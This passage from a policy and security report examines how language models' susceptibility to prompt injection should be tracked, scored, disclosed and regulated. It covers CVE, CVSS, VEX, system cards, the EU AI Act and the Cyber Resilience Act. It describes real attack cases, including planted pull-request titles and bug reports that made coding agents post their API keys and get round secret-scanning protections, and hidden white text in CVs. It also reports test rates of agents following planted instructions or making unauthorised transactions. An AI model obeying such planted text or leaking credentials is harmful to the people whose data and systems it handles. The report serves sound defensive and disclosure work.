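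CVE-2004-2761, which the rules mention, is a precedent for an identifier that covers a standing property. It concerns MD5, an old cryptographic algorithm that became insecure as attacks improved. Unlike MD5 users, who could switch to a better algorithm, users of language models have no alternative that is immune to prompt injection.

Under another provision, the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not normally count as a vulnerability. By this rule, getting an email past Microsoft's injection filter would not by itself have qualified for an identifier, but the missed link format probably could have. The rule could also cover a model's trained resistance, since that is an imperfect mitigation too. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) gave the example of an exception for a product that explicitly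 claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. The 2026 edition's examples are instead a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and one that has a specific flaw in its implementation.

The most relevant provision deals with products that become vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If that functionality can be used securely, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier. Otherwise, one identifier covers them all. When the assigner is unsure, each product should get its own.

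For language models, the answer depends on what the model is used for. A company can build a summariser without tools or private data, so a summariser that leaks secrets has a flaw of its own. Nobody has found a fully secure design for an assistant that must act on strangers' requests, which supports assigning one identifier to the model. Because models are used for both kinds of job and much is uncertain, the rule mostly points to separate identifiers for separate products.

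Existing practice fits this reading. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a toolkit for building agents, received an identifier in August 2026 because a prompt injection could bypass the step where a user approves commands. Version 0.8.0 fixed the flaw.

In 2026, the CVE Program seems to have spent more effort on flaws that AI finds than on flaws in AI. Its July forum, for which more than 700 people registered, was about the large volume of AI-generated reports. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover in other people's software. Part of the pilot does suit prompt injection, because it encourages these companies to record the configuration and exposure that an attack depends on, and tells them not to assign an identifier if the dangerous set-up has no real-world relevance.

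#### Bounties

Many companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and each sets its own rules about what earns a reward. A researcher reported one of the flaws listed in GCVE's *CWE-1427* through the bounty programme at GitLab, which makes software for storing and reviewing code. The researcher showed that prompt injection could extract the contents of a private discussion, and GitLab fixed the problem in three updates. Because the report identified a product, a victim and a loss, it had a much stronger claim to a reward than a report showing only that a model sometimes obeys planted text.

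A company can exclude prompt injection from its rewards, but that doesn't decide whether a case is a vulnerability. If the company also assigns CVE identifiers, its disclosure policy must not prevent it from following the CVE rules.

### Scoring a component whose host system is unknown

CVSS works best when the product determines the harm. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for the CVSS version that Microsoft and NVD used describes the Base metrics as qualities that stay constant "over time and across user environments". A model's susceptibility is fairly constant across environments, but the harm it causes varies with the environment.

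Software libraries raise the same problem, since their developers don't know which programs will use them. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the library's analyst should score a reasonable worst case and explain the assumptions, and that the team behind each product using the library should then score that product. For a library that converts images, the analyst should assume that some program will feed it images from strangers on the internet.

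This advice gives nearly useless scores when applied to a language model. The table uses the version 3.1 formula and assumes, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak, that the attack is easy, works over a network, and needs no account or help from the victim.

| Role | Assumed harm | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser without tools | Low harm to integrity | 5.3 |
| Mail assistant, scored as Microsoft scored EchoLeak | High loss of confidentiality, low harm to integrity, changed scope | 9.3 |
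| Coding agent with deployment credentials | High harm of every kind, changed scope | 10.0 |

People build coding agents with deployment credentials, so such an agent is a reasonable worst case for almost any capable model. Every such model would score 10.0. The formula does not include an attack success rate. The closest metric is attack complexity, which is either low or high, and changing it to high lowers the coding agent's score only to 9.0. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts and one that fails nine times in ten would therefore score at most one point apart.

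Some library maintainers refuse to guess how severe a flaw is. Carlos O'Donell, who works on glibc, a library that most Linux programs rely on, explains in *CNA Rules Version 4.0 update and impact to glibc CNA* (2024) that the project assigns no CVSS scores because it can't know how others build and integrate the library. A model's maker could reasonably do the same, but others might then assign scores themselves. NVD assigns worst-case values when a supplier withholds details about a flaw.

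*OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* describes a scoring system that is still in development. Version 0.8, which appeared in March 2026, adds factors such as an agent's autonomy and the range of its tools to a CVSS score. This should help an integrator explain why the coding agent is more dangerous than the summariser. It helps the maker much less, because autonomy and tools belong to the host system. Of the four factors of severity, these additions mostly describe reach and recovery, so a maker still has to report susceptibility separately.

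### Trying VEX on the mail assistant

A VEX statement gives a product one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier that chooses "not affected" can give one of the five reasons in CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022). Suppose susceptibility to prompt injection were a tracked flaw in the model, and the furniture company had to choose a status for Ana's assistant.

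| Possible reason for "not affected" | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The component is not present | No, the assistant is built on the model |
| The vulnerable code is not present | No, the susceptibility is spread through the model, and nobody can cut it out |
| The vulnerable code never runs | No, the model runs on every job |
| An adversary can't control it | No, any supplier can send an email |
| Built-in protections already exist | Only if they prevent the attack, and a filter just makes it less likely |

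The accurate status is "affected", and it would probably remain so in every future version. The same is true of nearly every other product that passes outside text to a model. CISA's guidance allows only one status per flaw for each product version, so the company couldn't report that it had prevented theft but not misleading summaries.

VEX works much better with a narrower flaw. For example, an entry could read "an outsider's email can make the assistant send company files to an unregistered address". Version 1 is affected. In version 2, ordinary code blocks messages to unregistered addresses, so the company can mark this flaw as fixed even though the model is as susceptible as before. A registered supplier could still receive the wrong file, and that would need its own entry.

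### Spectre and Rowhammer

Computer hardware has had similar problems. Two well-known flaws come from how chips work, and the industry has managed both for years without fully fixing either.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, affects most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. It discards the results of wrong guesses, but those results leave traces in its fast temporary memory, from which a malicious program can infer secrets such as passwords. Processors without this guessing would be far slower, so makers kept it. They issued updates to limit the guessing in sensitive places, and developers of operating systems and browsers isolated programs and websites from one another more strictly. The original attacks received two CVE identifiers, and later variants received their own.

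Rowhammer affects memory chips. If a program accesses one row of memory cells often enough, electrical disturbance can change data in neighbouring rows. Researchers described the effect in 2014, and in 2015 others used it to take over a computer. Apple set a useful precedent by assigning CVE-2015-3693 to its own Mac firmware, which refreshed the memory too seldom. It fixed the firmware by making it refresh the memory more often. The entry covered how Apple's product used the chips, so Apple could close it without changing the chips.

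Rowhammer also shows that a defence can look complete and still fail. Memory makers added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours, and some advertised the new chips as free of the problem. In 2020 and 2021, researchers found access patterns that the circuits missed. Opus 5 looked similarly strong until Anthropic tested it against the stronger version of Shade.

The comparison has limits. An attacker who uses Spectre or Rowhammer generally has to run code on the victim's machine, whereas prompt injection may take only an email. Hardware makers can also explain the physical cause of a flaw and design specific barriers around it, but nobody can yet trace a model's mistake to a cause in that much detail. However, a chip stays in a computer for years, while the maker of a hosted model can replace it overnight with one that is more or less susceptible.

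### A usable meaning of "known vulnerability"

The hardware cases suggest keeping two kinds of entry. Laws use the phrase "known vulnerability" in their own ways, but in documentation, a component's susceptibility to prompt injection is a known vulnerability in the sense of a documented standing property. The maker describes it for each version of the component, with measured attack success rates and test conditions, and keeps the entry open as long as attacks still succeed, even if a better model changes the rates.

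Each exploitable host system then has separate entries for the specific things an attacker can make it do. Each entry can have an owner, a severity score, a VEX status and a repair date. EchoLeak was such an entry, and Microsoft could close it without claiming to have removed the model's susceptibility to prompt injection. An integrator that reads about such a case should check whether its own system allows the same thing.

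Integrators will have to keep many of these entries themselves. The furniture company, for example, built its assistant only for its own staff, and under the CVE rules a product that was never publicly available should not get an identifier. If an outsider's email can make that assistant send out the price list, no public database will list the flaw.

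## What makers disclose and what rules require

No public database lists flaws in the furniture company's own assistant, so the IT department depends mainly on the model's maker to learn how susceptible it is to prompt injection. Some makers publish long tables of test results, and others publish almost nothing. European law will require more from them over the next two years, although hardly any of it mentions prompt injection.

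### Five makers compared

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the most about prompt injection. Anthropic's fullest results are in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports tests of injection alongside malicious uses of coding and computer-use agents. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November card for Fable 5.2 again has a section on prompt injection in agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers direct and indirect attacks.

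Google divides its information among documents for different readers. The stated purpose of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is to give essential information about limitations, mitigations and safety performance, partly for developers who build on the model. Google put the detail on injection in a separate research paper about defending Gemini 2.5 and announced that paper in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). It also provides a help page for administrators of its office software.

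Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have both released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its 2025 card for Llama 4, Meta tells developers not to deploy the models on their own but to add guardrails, and it supplies some, including a filter for injected prompts. It tested that filter on agents in a separate paper. DeepSeek's 2025 card for R1-0528 has capability scores and instructions for running the model, but no injection results. (Both companies have released newer models since.)

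| Maker | Uses tested for injection | Is the attacker described? | With and without safeguards? | What an integrator can do with the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, computer use, browsing, tool use | Yes, with the number of attempts | Yes, for many tests | Estimate the susceptibility of a similar agent |
| OpenAI | Coding, computer use, tool use, direct attacks | Partly | No matched pair for injection | Compare OpenAI's models with each other |
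| Google | Tool use, in the 2025 paper | Yes | Yes, for several defences | Learn how to run a test, on an older model |
| Meta | General agent tasks, in the paper on its filter | Yes, a public benchmark | Yes | Install the filter, then test the whole system |
| DeepSeek | None in the card | No | No | Look for outside tests or run some |

Outside testers have filled part of the gap for open-weight models. NIST tested R1-0528 in 2025 and found that agents built on it were, on average, twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. PromptArmor's benchmark also covers open-weight models and compares Chinese models with American ones. Such tests are useful, but they appear when somebody has the time and money to run them, which may be long after an integrator has chosen a model.

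### Gaps in the detailed cards

Even a long system card may not cover the integrator's own use. The furniture company's mail assistant reads text and calls tools, but doesn't use a browser or a screen. The nearest match in the Fable 5.1 card is the tool-use part of Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, none of which succeeded. Shade, an automated attacker that adapts, targeted coding and computer use instead. The IT department therefore has an excellent result against old attacks, but has to guess how the model would do against someone who refines attacks by trying them on it.

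OpenAI used to run a test that sounds closer to Ana's assistant, called "Connectors" after the links between ChatGPT and outside services. OpenAI has retired it, along with another test on search and function calling, because recent models score too well for the results to be informative. That is a sensible reason to drop a test for comparing models, but a customer who wants to know about connectors loses the only result under that heading. Even a near-perfect score on old attacks did not prove that a model would resist better ones.

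OpenAI describes its attackers more fully for jailbreaks than for injection. In the fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so the result gives some idea of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. For injection, OpenAI reports average success per query against GPT-Red's attacks, but doesn't separate results by whether the attacker had supplied training data or state the number of scenarios. The failure rate for indirect injection fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, but Astra's training had included attacks from the same GPT-Red programme.

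The outside result in the card comes from Gray Swan's arena. Attackers got 15 tries at each scenario and succeeded in 8.5% of them on average against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the 8.5% to Astra's "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" but doesn't specify the safeguards or give a rate without them, so a company that reaches Astra through its own software can't tell whether the figure applies to it. The company also can't safely compare the 8.5% with Anthropic's figures, because OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic 1,804, evidently from different versions of the set.

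#### Useful results under other headings

One of the Astra card's most relevant tests is in the alignment chapter, so an integrator who reads only the injection section will miss it. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment without internet access but with a simulated message board, already filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. The test fits the definition of indirect injection because the messages came from a party with no authority over the task, although OpenAI calls it unintended communication between agents.

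The same chapter includes a comparison with and without a safeguard, though for mistakes in general rather than injection. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, once without a written policy and once with one that told the model when to stop and ask the user.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
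|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

An integrator can use this format. The policy is ordinary text, so the furniture company could write one for Ana's assistant, and the table shows roughly what to expect. A policy would help a lot with the older model. With Astra, it seems to reduce unauthorised transactions but doesn't reduce data leaks, and the small increase in leaks is probably noise.

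#### Product names and model names

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5's prompt injection results applied "by extension" to Fable 5. Both names refer to the same model, but Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to an older model, so the results may not apply to Fable 5.

Anthropic was more open about this in September. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that the company put Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 in one benchmark table for the first time. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote. In the card's browser test, eight attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself. paddo overlooks these and says that every successful attack in the card's tests ran on the fallback model, which is true of the coding tests with Shade. An integrator who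 believed the blog would conclude that Fable 5.1 never fails, and might turn off defences that it needs.

OpenAI's customers have to work out which document applies to their model. OpenAI published an update on GPT-5.6 in August 2026 and the Astra card in September, to which it later added an appendix on two smaller models. It updated those two in October, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. Injection results can also be added after a card is published, as TechRepublic reported of the August figures for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also warns that a new card's figures for older models may describe later versions of those models, so customers still using the original versions can't rely on the comparison column.

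### An erratum that matters

Anthropic has corrected results that it had mistakenly labelled "without thinking". The label matters because integrators choose whether to use thinking. Thinking costs money and slows the model down, so a company that processes thousands of emails a day has good reason to turn it off, and will look at the results with that label to see what it would lose.

Against the stronger Shade, Sonnet 5 failed on 19% of attempts with thinking and 40% without. If the row labelled "without thinking" contained runs with thinking on, the two rows would look much the same, and the company would conclude that turning thinking off did not raise the failure rate. Nobody would spot the error from the number alone, because 19% is a plausible rate.

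A correction helps only if it reaches the people who used the old figure. OpenAI puts a dated change log at the top of the Astra card. On September 22, for example, it recorded that it had revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because of a misconfigured test. The entry doesn't give the old scores, so a reader who had relied on them would need a saved copy to compare. Readers who never return to the page won't see the correction at all, and an IT department that approved a model in early September had no particular reason to return.

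### Comment and control

A case from April 2026 shows how a warning can exist without reaching the people who need it. The security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack on three coding agents that work inside GitHub, where many companies store and review their code. Guan called it "Comment and Control", according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The attack affected GitHub's Copilot Agent, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review.

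All three read text that outsiders may be able to write, such as a bug report or the title of a pull request (a proposed code change). They also run in an environment that can contain secrets, including the API key, a password that lets software use a paid model. According to diyhaven858's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, Guan put an instruction in the title of a pull request, and Anthropic's agent posted its own API key as a comment. Google's agent published its key in a similar way after reading a planted bug report. The attacker didn't need a server to receive the stolen data, because GitHub displayed it.

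GitHub also protected its agent by removing secrets from the agent's environment, scanning for leaked secrets and restricting network access. Guan reported bypassing all three protections, in the disclosure that ThreatCluster reposted.

Some projects were not exposed to outsiders, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from a workflow that starts when someone proposes a change from their own copy of a project. But an agent needs its API key to work, so a company that wants it to review outsiders' changes has to choose a setting that supplies the key.

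#### Had the maker warned anyone?

infosecge's *Comment and Control* presents this as the first injection finding that a vendor's own system card had predicted, and diyhaven858 makes the same claim in its headline. The vendor is Anthropic. The claim gives the card too much credit.

Anthropic's system cards had reported since 2025 that planted instructions sometimes succeed against its models. That was a fair warning about the models, but it was general enough to cover nearly every injection ever reported. An integrator could not have learned from it that one particular GitHub tool kept a key within the agent's reach, which allowed the credential to be stolen once the model obeyed the planted instructions.

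The more useful warning is in the README, the instructions that accompany the tool, where Anthropic states that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and that people should use it only on trusted pull requests. A project's maintainers can act on this by requiring a person to approve outsiders' changes before the agent reads them. It is unclear whether the warning was there before Guan reported the flaw. If Anthropic added it afterwards, the people whose keys were at risk had installed the tool without a warning specific to it.

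According to VibecodedThis, in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*, the three companies paid Guan bounties, including $1,337 from Google, but assigned no CVE identifiers and published no advisories. A company running an old copy of one of these tools would therefore have had to learn about the problem from the press. securityv0 (2026) sensibly recommends searching recent comments for strings that look like API keys and treating any match as a top-priority incident, although any key found this way is already public.

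### What the law names and what it implies

The word "injection" rarely appears in the applicable rules. The table covers the main European laws and the voluntary standards an integrator is most likely to come across.

| Text | Status | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 13, 15 and 25) | Law, with a start date of December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Implied |
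| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Article 53 and Annex XII) | Law, in application since August 2, 2025 | Implied at most |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law, with reporting duties since September 11, 2026 and most others from December 11, 2027 | Implied |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard | Named in the introduction |
| NIST's work on agents | Voluntary guidance and consultations | Named |
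| CycloneDX and SPDX, formats for bills of materials | Voluntary | Neither named nor clearly implied |

Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems were to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone both dates, largely because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready.

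#### The AI Act and a CV screener

Ana's mail assistant is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, but software that filters job applications is. If the furniture company builds its own CV screener, it becomes the "provider" and is responsible for the whole system, even though it bought the model from someone else.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". White text on a white background that tells the screener to recommend an applicant fits that second description well. Security measures need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and they may prevent an attack, detect it, respond to it or control its effects.

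Article 13 covers the instructions for use, which the provider writes for whoever operates the system. They must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. If a software company sells a CV screener and knows that the screener follows hidden instructions more often when CVs arrive as plain text, that is a foreseeable circumstance, and on a natural reading the company has to disclose it.

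The software company can run its own tests, but it will find it hard to state an expected level of robustness without information from the model's maker. Article 25 requires the provider and its supplier to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so in principle the article also applies to the maker of an open-weight model. It is unclear how a small software company would get such an agreement from a large AI maker, other than by accepting its standard terms.

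#### What a model's maker owes its customers

Article 53 applies directly to makers of general-purpose models, whether or not the customer's system is high-risk. These makers must give integrators documentation that provides "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and helps integrators meet their own duties under the Act, though the makers may protect their trade secrets.

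The minimum contents listed in Annex XII include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, how the model interacts with outside software, the formats of its inputs and outputs, the maximum size of those inputs (the Act's example is the length of the context window) and information about the training data. No entry covers attacks, so a maker could complete every item without disclosing that the model sometimes follows instructions in the emails it reads.

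It would then be relying on the list and ignoring the sentence that introduces it. Susceptibility to injection is a limitation in any ordinary sense of the word, and the seller of a CV screener can't meet Article 13 without knowing about it. Article 53 is therefore better read as requiring makers to disclose it in some form. How much detail they must give is much less certain. A sentence saying the model "may follow instructions in untrusted content" might be enough, even though it wouldn't help anyone choose between two models.

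Article 53 of the EU AI Act includes a duty to inform integrators, not the public, so a public model card with little detail doesn't prove that a maker is breaking the law. The maker may give customers more in private. Makers of open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from this duty unless their model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce the article since August 2026, and makers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

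### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies sell in the EU. It doesn't cover the furniture company's assistant, because the company built it for its own staff and doesn't sell it. It does cover a similar assistant sold as an installable program. A model sold on its own and available only as an online service is mostly outside the Act. However, the Act can cover remote processing that a product needs in order to work, if the product's manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed.

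Three sets of duties matter here:

- Under Article 13, manufacturers must use due diligence when they build in other people's components, so that the components don't compromise the product's security. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component.
- Under Annex II, the information for users must cover known or foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks. If the product is meant for integration into other products, the manufacturer must also give integrators the information they need to comply.
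- Under Annex I, manufacturers must place products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

The integrator clause in Annex II comes closer than anything in the AI Act to requiring what the furniture company wants from its supplier, but it covers only products. A downloadable model sold commercially could count as one, but most of the strongest models are online services.

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. If a criminal's email made the commercial mail assistant forward a customer's files, the manufacturer would probably have to report it. It would then have to decide whether the vulnerability was the missing check on recipients or the model's susceptibility to prompt injection. It could fix only the first, by adding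 the check.

### Can a product with a susceptible model comply?

The rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities applies from December 2027, so no authority has yet had to decide what it means for language models. The rule's text supports two quite different interpretations.

A strict reading of the rules rests on their definitions. A vulnerability is "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operational conditions. Susceptibility to prompt injection meets both definitions, since researchers have repeatedly used it to steal data from working products. It is also known, because makers publish the rates at which attacks succeed. Neither definition depends on whether a repair exists. On this reading, a manufacturer that sells an assistant built on a model with a published failure rate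 is selling a product with a known exploitable vulnerability, and it is no defence that all its competitors do the same.

If that were right, nobody could legally sell a product in which a language model reads text from strangers. The legislators can't have intended this, because they expected AI products to fall under the Act and wrote an article on how high-risk AI systems can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Act.

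The wording also gives some support to a more lenient reading. The rule is in a list in Annex I that applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable", and the general requirement is for an appropriate level of security, not complete security. The definition concerns a weakness of the product, so a summariser without tools or private data arguably has no vulnerability that an adversary could use effectively, even though it contains a susceptible component.

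Manufacturers misapply the lenient reading when they use it to excuse every vulnerability. A risk assessment can show that an attack does little damage or that other parts of the product stop it. But a known route to the customer's files is still a vulnerability even if the attack works only once in a thousand attempts, because an attacker can send a thousand emails.

The most defensible reading applies the rule to specific attack routes through the product. If the manufacturer knows that a stranger's email can make its assistant send any file to any address, it shouldn't sell the assistant until that route is closed, however good the model's test scores are. It can close the route with ordinary code, then sell the product while telling users what an injected instruction could still do and looking for other routes. This reading gives the rule some force without banning the technology. It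 is harder to apply to an assistant that has to act on strangers' requests, because code can't block every harmful one. A regulator could reasonably accept a small remaining risk there, or allow the assistant to be sold only if it needs a person's approval to act.

### ETSI's baseline

The European standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, a baseline for the security of AI models and systems. The standard is based on a British government code of practice and covers a system from design to retirement. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software.

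The most relevant provision of the ETSI standard covers threats that a developer can't resolve. The developer must tell the system's operators about them so that the operators can include them in their own threat models, and the operators must tell the end users. The standard recommends describing the risk, its potential impact and what people can do about it. No maker can fully prevent prompt injection, so a maker that follows the standard has to disclose it. ETSI's text is therefore clearer on this point than either of the EU laws. The standard is voluntary, though a customer can make it a condition of purchase. The furniture company would also have duties under it, because the company both builds and operates its assistant.

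### NIST's work on agents

NIST is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about the security of AI agents and cited indirect prompt injection as an example of the risks. The following month, it announced an initiative on standards for agents.

Another part of NIST published a concept paper in February on the identity and authorisation of agents, with questions about how organisations can prevent and limit prompt injection. The paper also covers a problem seen in the Azure DevOps case, where the logs recorded the agent's actions under the reviewer's name. If an agent had its own identity and narrower permissions, the logs would show more clearly what it did, and a successful injection could expose less. NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with versions for single agents and for groups of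 agents. None of this binds private companies, but NIST's documents often end up in contracts and other bodies' standards.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. After the Log4j flaw, companies with such lists could find the affected products in minutes, while others searched for weeks. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to produce a machine-readable list of at least the top-level components. The Act does not specifically address AI models, and a tool that builds the list by scanning installed files will not find a model the product accesses over the internet.

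The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe AI models. CycloneDX added entries for them in 2023, with fields for technical limitations and for performance metrics with confidence intervals. SPDX added an AI profile in 2024, with fields for limitations, metrics and a safety risk assessment. Neither has a standard field for prompt injection, so two makers would probably record it in different places, and a customer's software could not compare the entries.

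With a bill of materials, the furniture company would at least know which model and version its assistant uses, which helps when a maker corrects a card or replaces a model overnight. The bill would be more useful if it also listed the fallback models. One that named only Fable 5.1 would have been wrong about most of the requests in Anthropic's coding test with the stronger Shade. Including a success rate in the metrics field could do more harm than good, because other products would automatically copy the number into their own lists without any description of the attacker it was measured against.

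## What a record of residual susceptibility should contain

An attack success rate is of little use to an integrator without the test conditions, so a model's maker has to document both. Similarly, a pressure sensor manufacturer doesn't know whether a customer will install a sensor in a brewery or a chemical plant, but the customer still needs to know how the sensor can fail.

### How safety engineers document a part

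IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that protect people, such as one that shuts down a boiler before it overheats. A manufacturer that claims a part complies with the standard must supply a safety manual, which contains what an integrator needs to know to build the part into a larger system. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), guidance from a trade association, explains that the manual is needed because the manufacturer knows how the part fails under assumed conditions of use, while the integrator knows the rest of the system, the environment, and how staff can inspect and test the part.

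A component's manufacturer often can't tell which failures are dangerous. A valve that sticks open may be harmless if it carries cooling water but could feed a fire if it carries fuel. The manual therefore describes each type of failure and its frequency, and the integrator works out the consequences. The maker of a language model can likewise report its susceptibility to prompt injection and leave the integrator to work out the severity.

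ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier guesses what customers will require, designs the part accordingly, and lists its assumptions of use, which are the conditions that must hold for the part to work safely. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, analyses software that locks a car's steering column. If the speed reading is wrongly zero, the software can lock the steering of a moving car. A supplier that sold this software separately would have to list a reliable speed reading among its assumptions.

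The integrator must check every assumption and, if one doesn't hold, add protection or conclude that the part is unsuitable. ZVEI warns that customers can easily overlook how much work this takes. Chipmakers apply the same rule. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a safety manual for its chips, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all assumptions of use.

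*Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar proposal for AI. The proposal extends model cards with pre-conditions, which must hold before anyone uses the model, and post-conditions, which users can then expect.

A record for a language model can borrow much of its structure from the safety manual used for hardware, but it also has to describe the attacker. Electronic parts fail partly through wear and chance, whereas an attacker searches for the inputs most likely to cause a failure.

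### The fields

A field belongs in the record if it could change an integrator's decision.

#### What the maker tested

The record should start with the exact version of the model, its settings, and every fallback model that can answer a request, so that the integrator can decide whether the test results apply to the service it is buying. Without these details, the integrator may rely on results obtained with extended reasoning turned on and then turn it off to save money, or not realise that an older model will answer some of its requests. The maker should also specify the access route, because a safeguard in the maker's own app may be missing when a customer's software calls the model directly.

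The record should next list the channels through which the testers delivered untrusted content, such as email text, attachments, web pages or search results. This list helps the integrator decide what the component may read without further tests. If the maker writes only "tested on email", the furniture company may assume that this includes attachments and the sender's display name. The record should also state the content's format, since models seem to follow injected instructions more often when a web page arrives as plain text.

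The third field describes the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts at each. The integrator uses it to judge whether the attackers it will face are likely to be better or worse than the testers. The maker should state what the attacker knew, whether the attacker could revise its attacks after seeing the responses, whether the model had been trained against that attacker, and who judged success. Without these details, an integrator could mistake a good result against old attacks for resistance to new ones.

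Many existing documents leave this out. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About three quarters had safety-specific fields in their documentation, but the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", with no test method, observed failures or description of the attacks that weaken the model's safeguards.

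#### What happened in the tests

The results help the integrator decide whether to use the component and which safeguards to switch on. They should include the number of attempted and successful attacks, the success rates per attempt and per scenario, and an uncertainty interval. The maker should give these figures with and without each optional safeguard, and separately for each model that answered. It should also report how many ordinary jobs the component completed, because a safeguard that blocks real work makes the component less useful.

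Raw counts matter because a percentage can look more precise than it is. One success in 1,000 attempts and 100 in 100,000 are both 0.1%, but the first estimate is much less certain. The 61508 Association says that engineers can predict even hardware failure rates only to within a factor of ten or so, and it calls two or three decimal places inappropriate or even misleading.

The record should have a separate field for the worst outcomes that testers saw, however rare they were. A success rate gives the same weight to an attack that marks an email as read as to one that sends a confidential file to a stranger. Integrators who see only the rate may leave the component with a permission they would have removed if they had known about the leaked file.

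The maker should also list important conditions that it did not test, such as images, other languages or very long conversations. The integrator can then test or block them. Without this list, readers may assume that the untested conditions pose no problem. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for better safety arguments, warns that people who build a case for a system tend to interpret information in its favour. It recommends a systematic, documented search for "defeaters", or reasons why the argument might be wrong. A list of untested conditions is a modest version of this search, and a maker could go further by asking someone to argue that the component is unsafe for its recommended role.

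#### What the integrator has to do

The maker should list the roles a component is unsuited to, so that customers know before they spend months building a system around one. The list should describe each role by what the component can read and do, and explain why it is unsuitable. For example, "Do not let it send messages without approval if it can read confidential files" is specific enough for an integrator to see which permission causes the problem, whereas "Not for high-risk uses" is too vague. Makers have a commercial reason to keep this list short, so buyers should be suspicious if it is empty.

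The record should list the protections that the integrator must supply, which correspond to the assumptions of use. Without this list, the component's supplier and the integrator may each think that the other has dealt with a problem. Each protection should be specific enough to check. A tester can verify that the host system asks for confirmation before it sends a message to a new address, but not that it has "appropriate safeguards".

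The maker can also help with calculations that depend on the customer's system. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, a specification for industrial devices that exchange safety data, requires the manufacturer to explain how customers can calculate the response time of their own safety function. A model's maker can't calculate the expected harm for a furniture company, but it can similarly explain which success rate to use and when.

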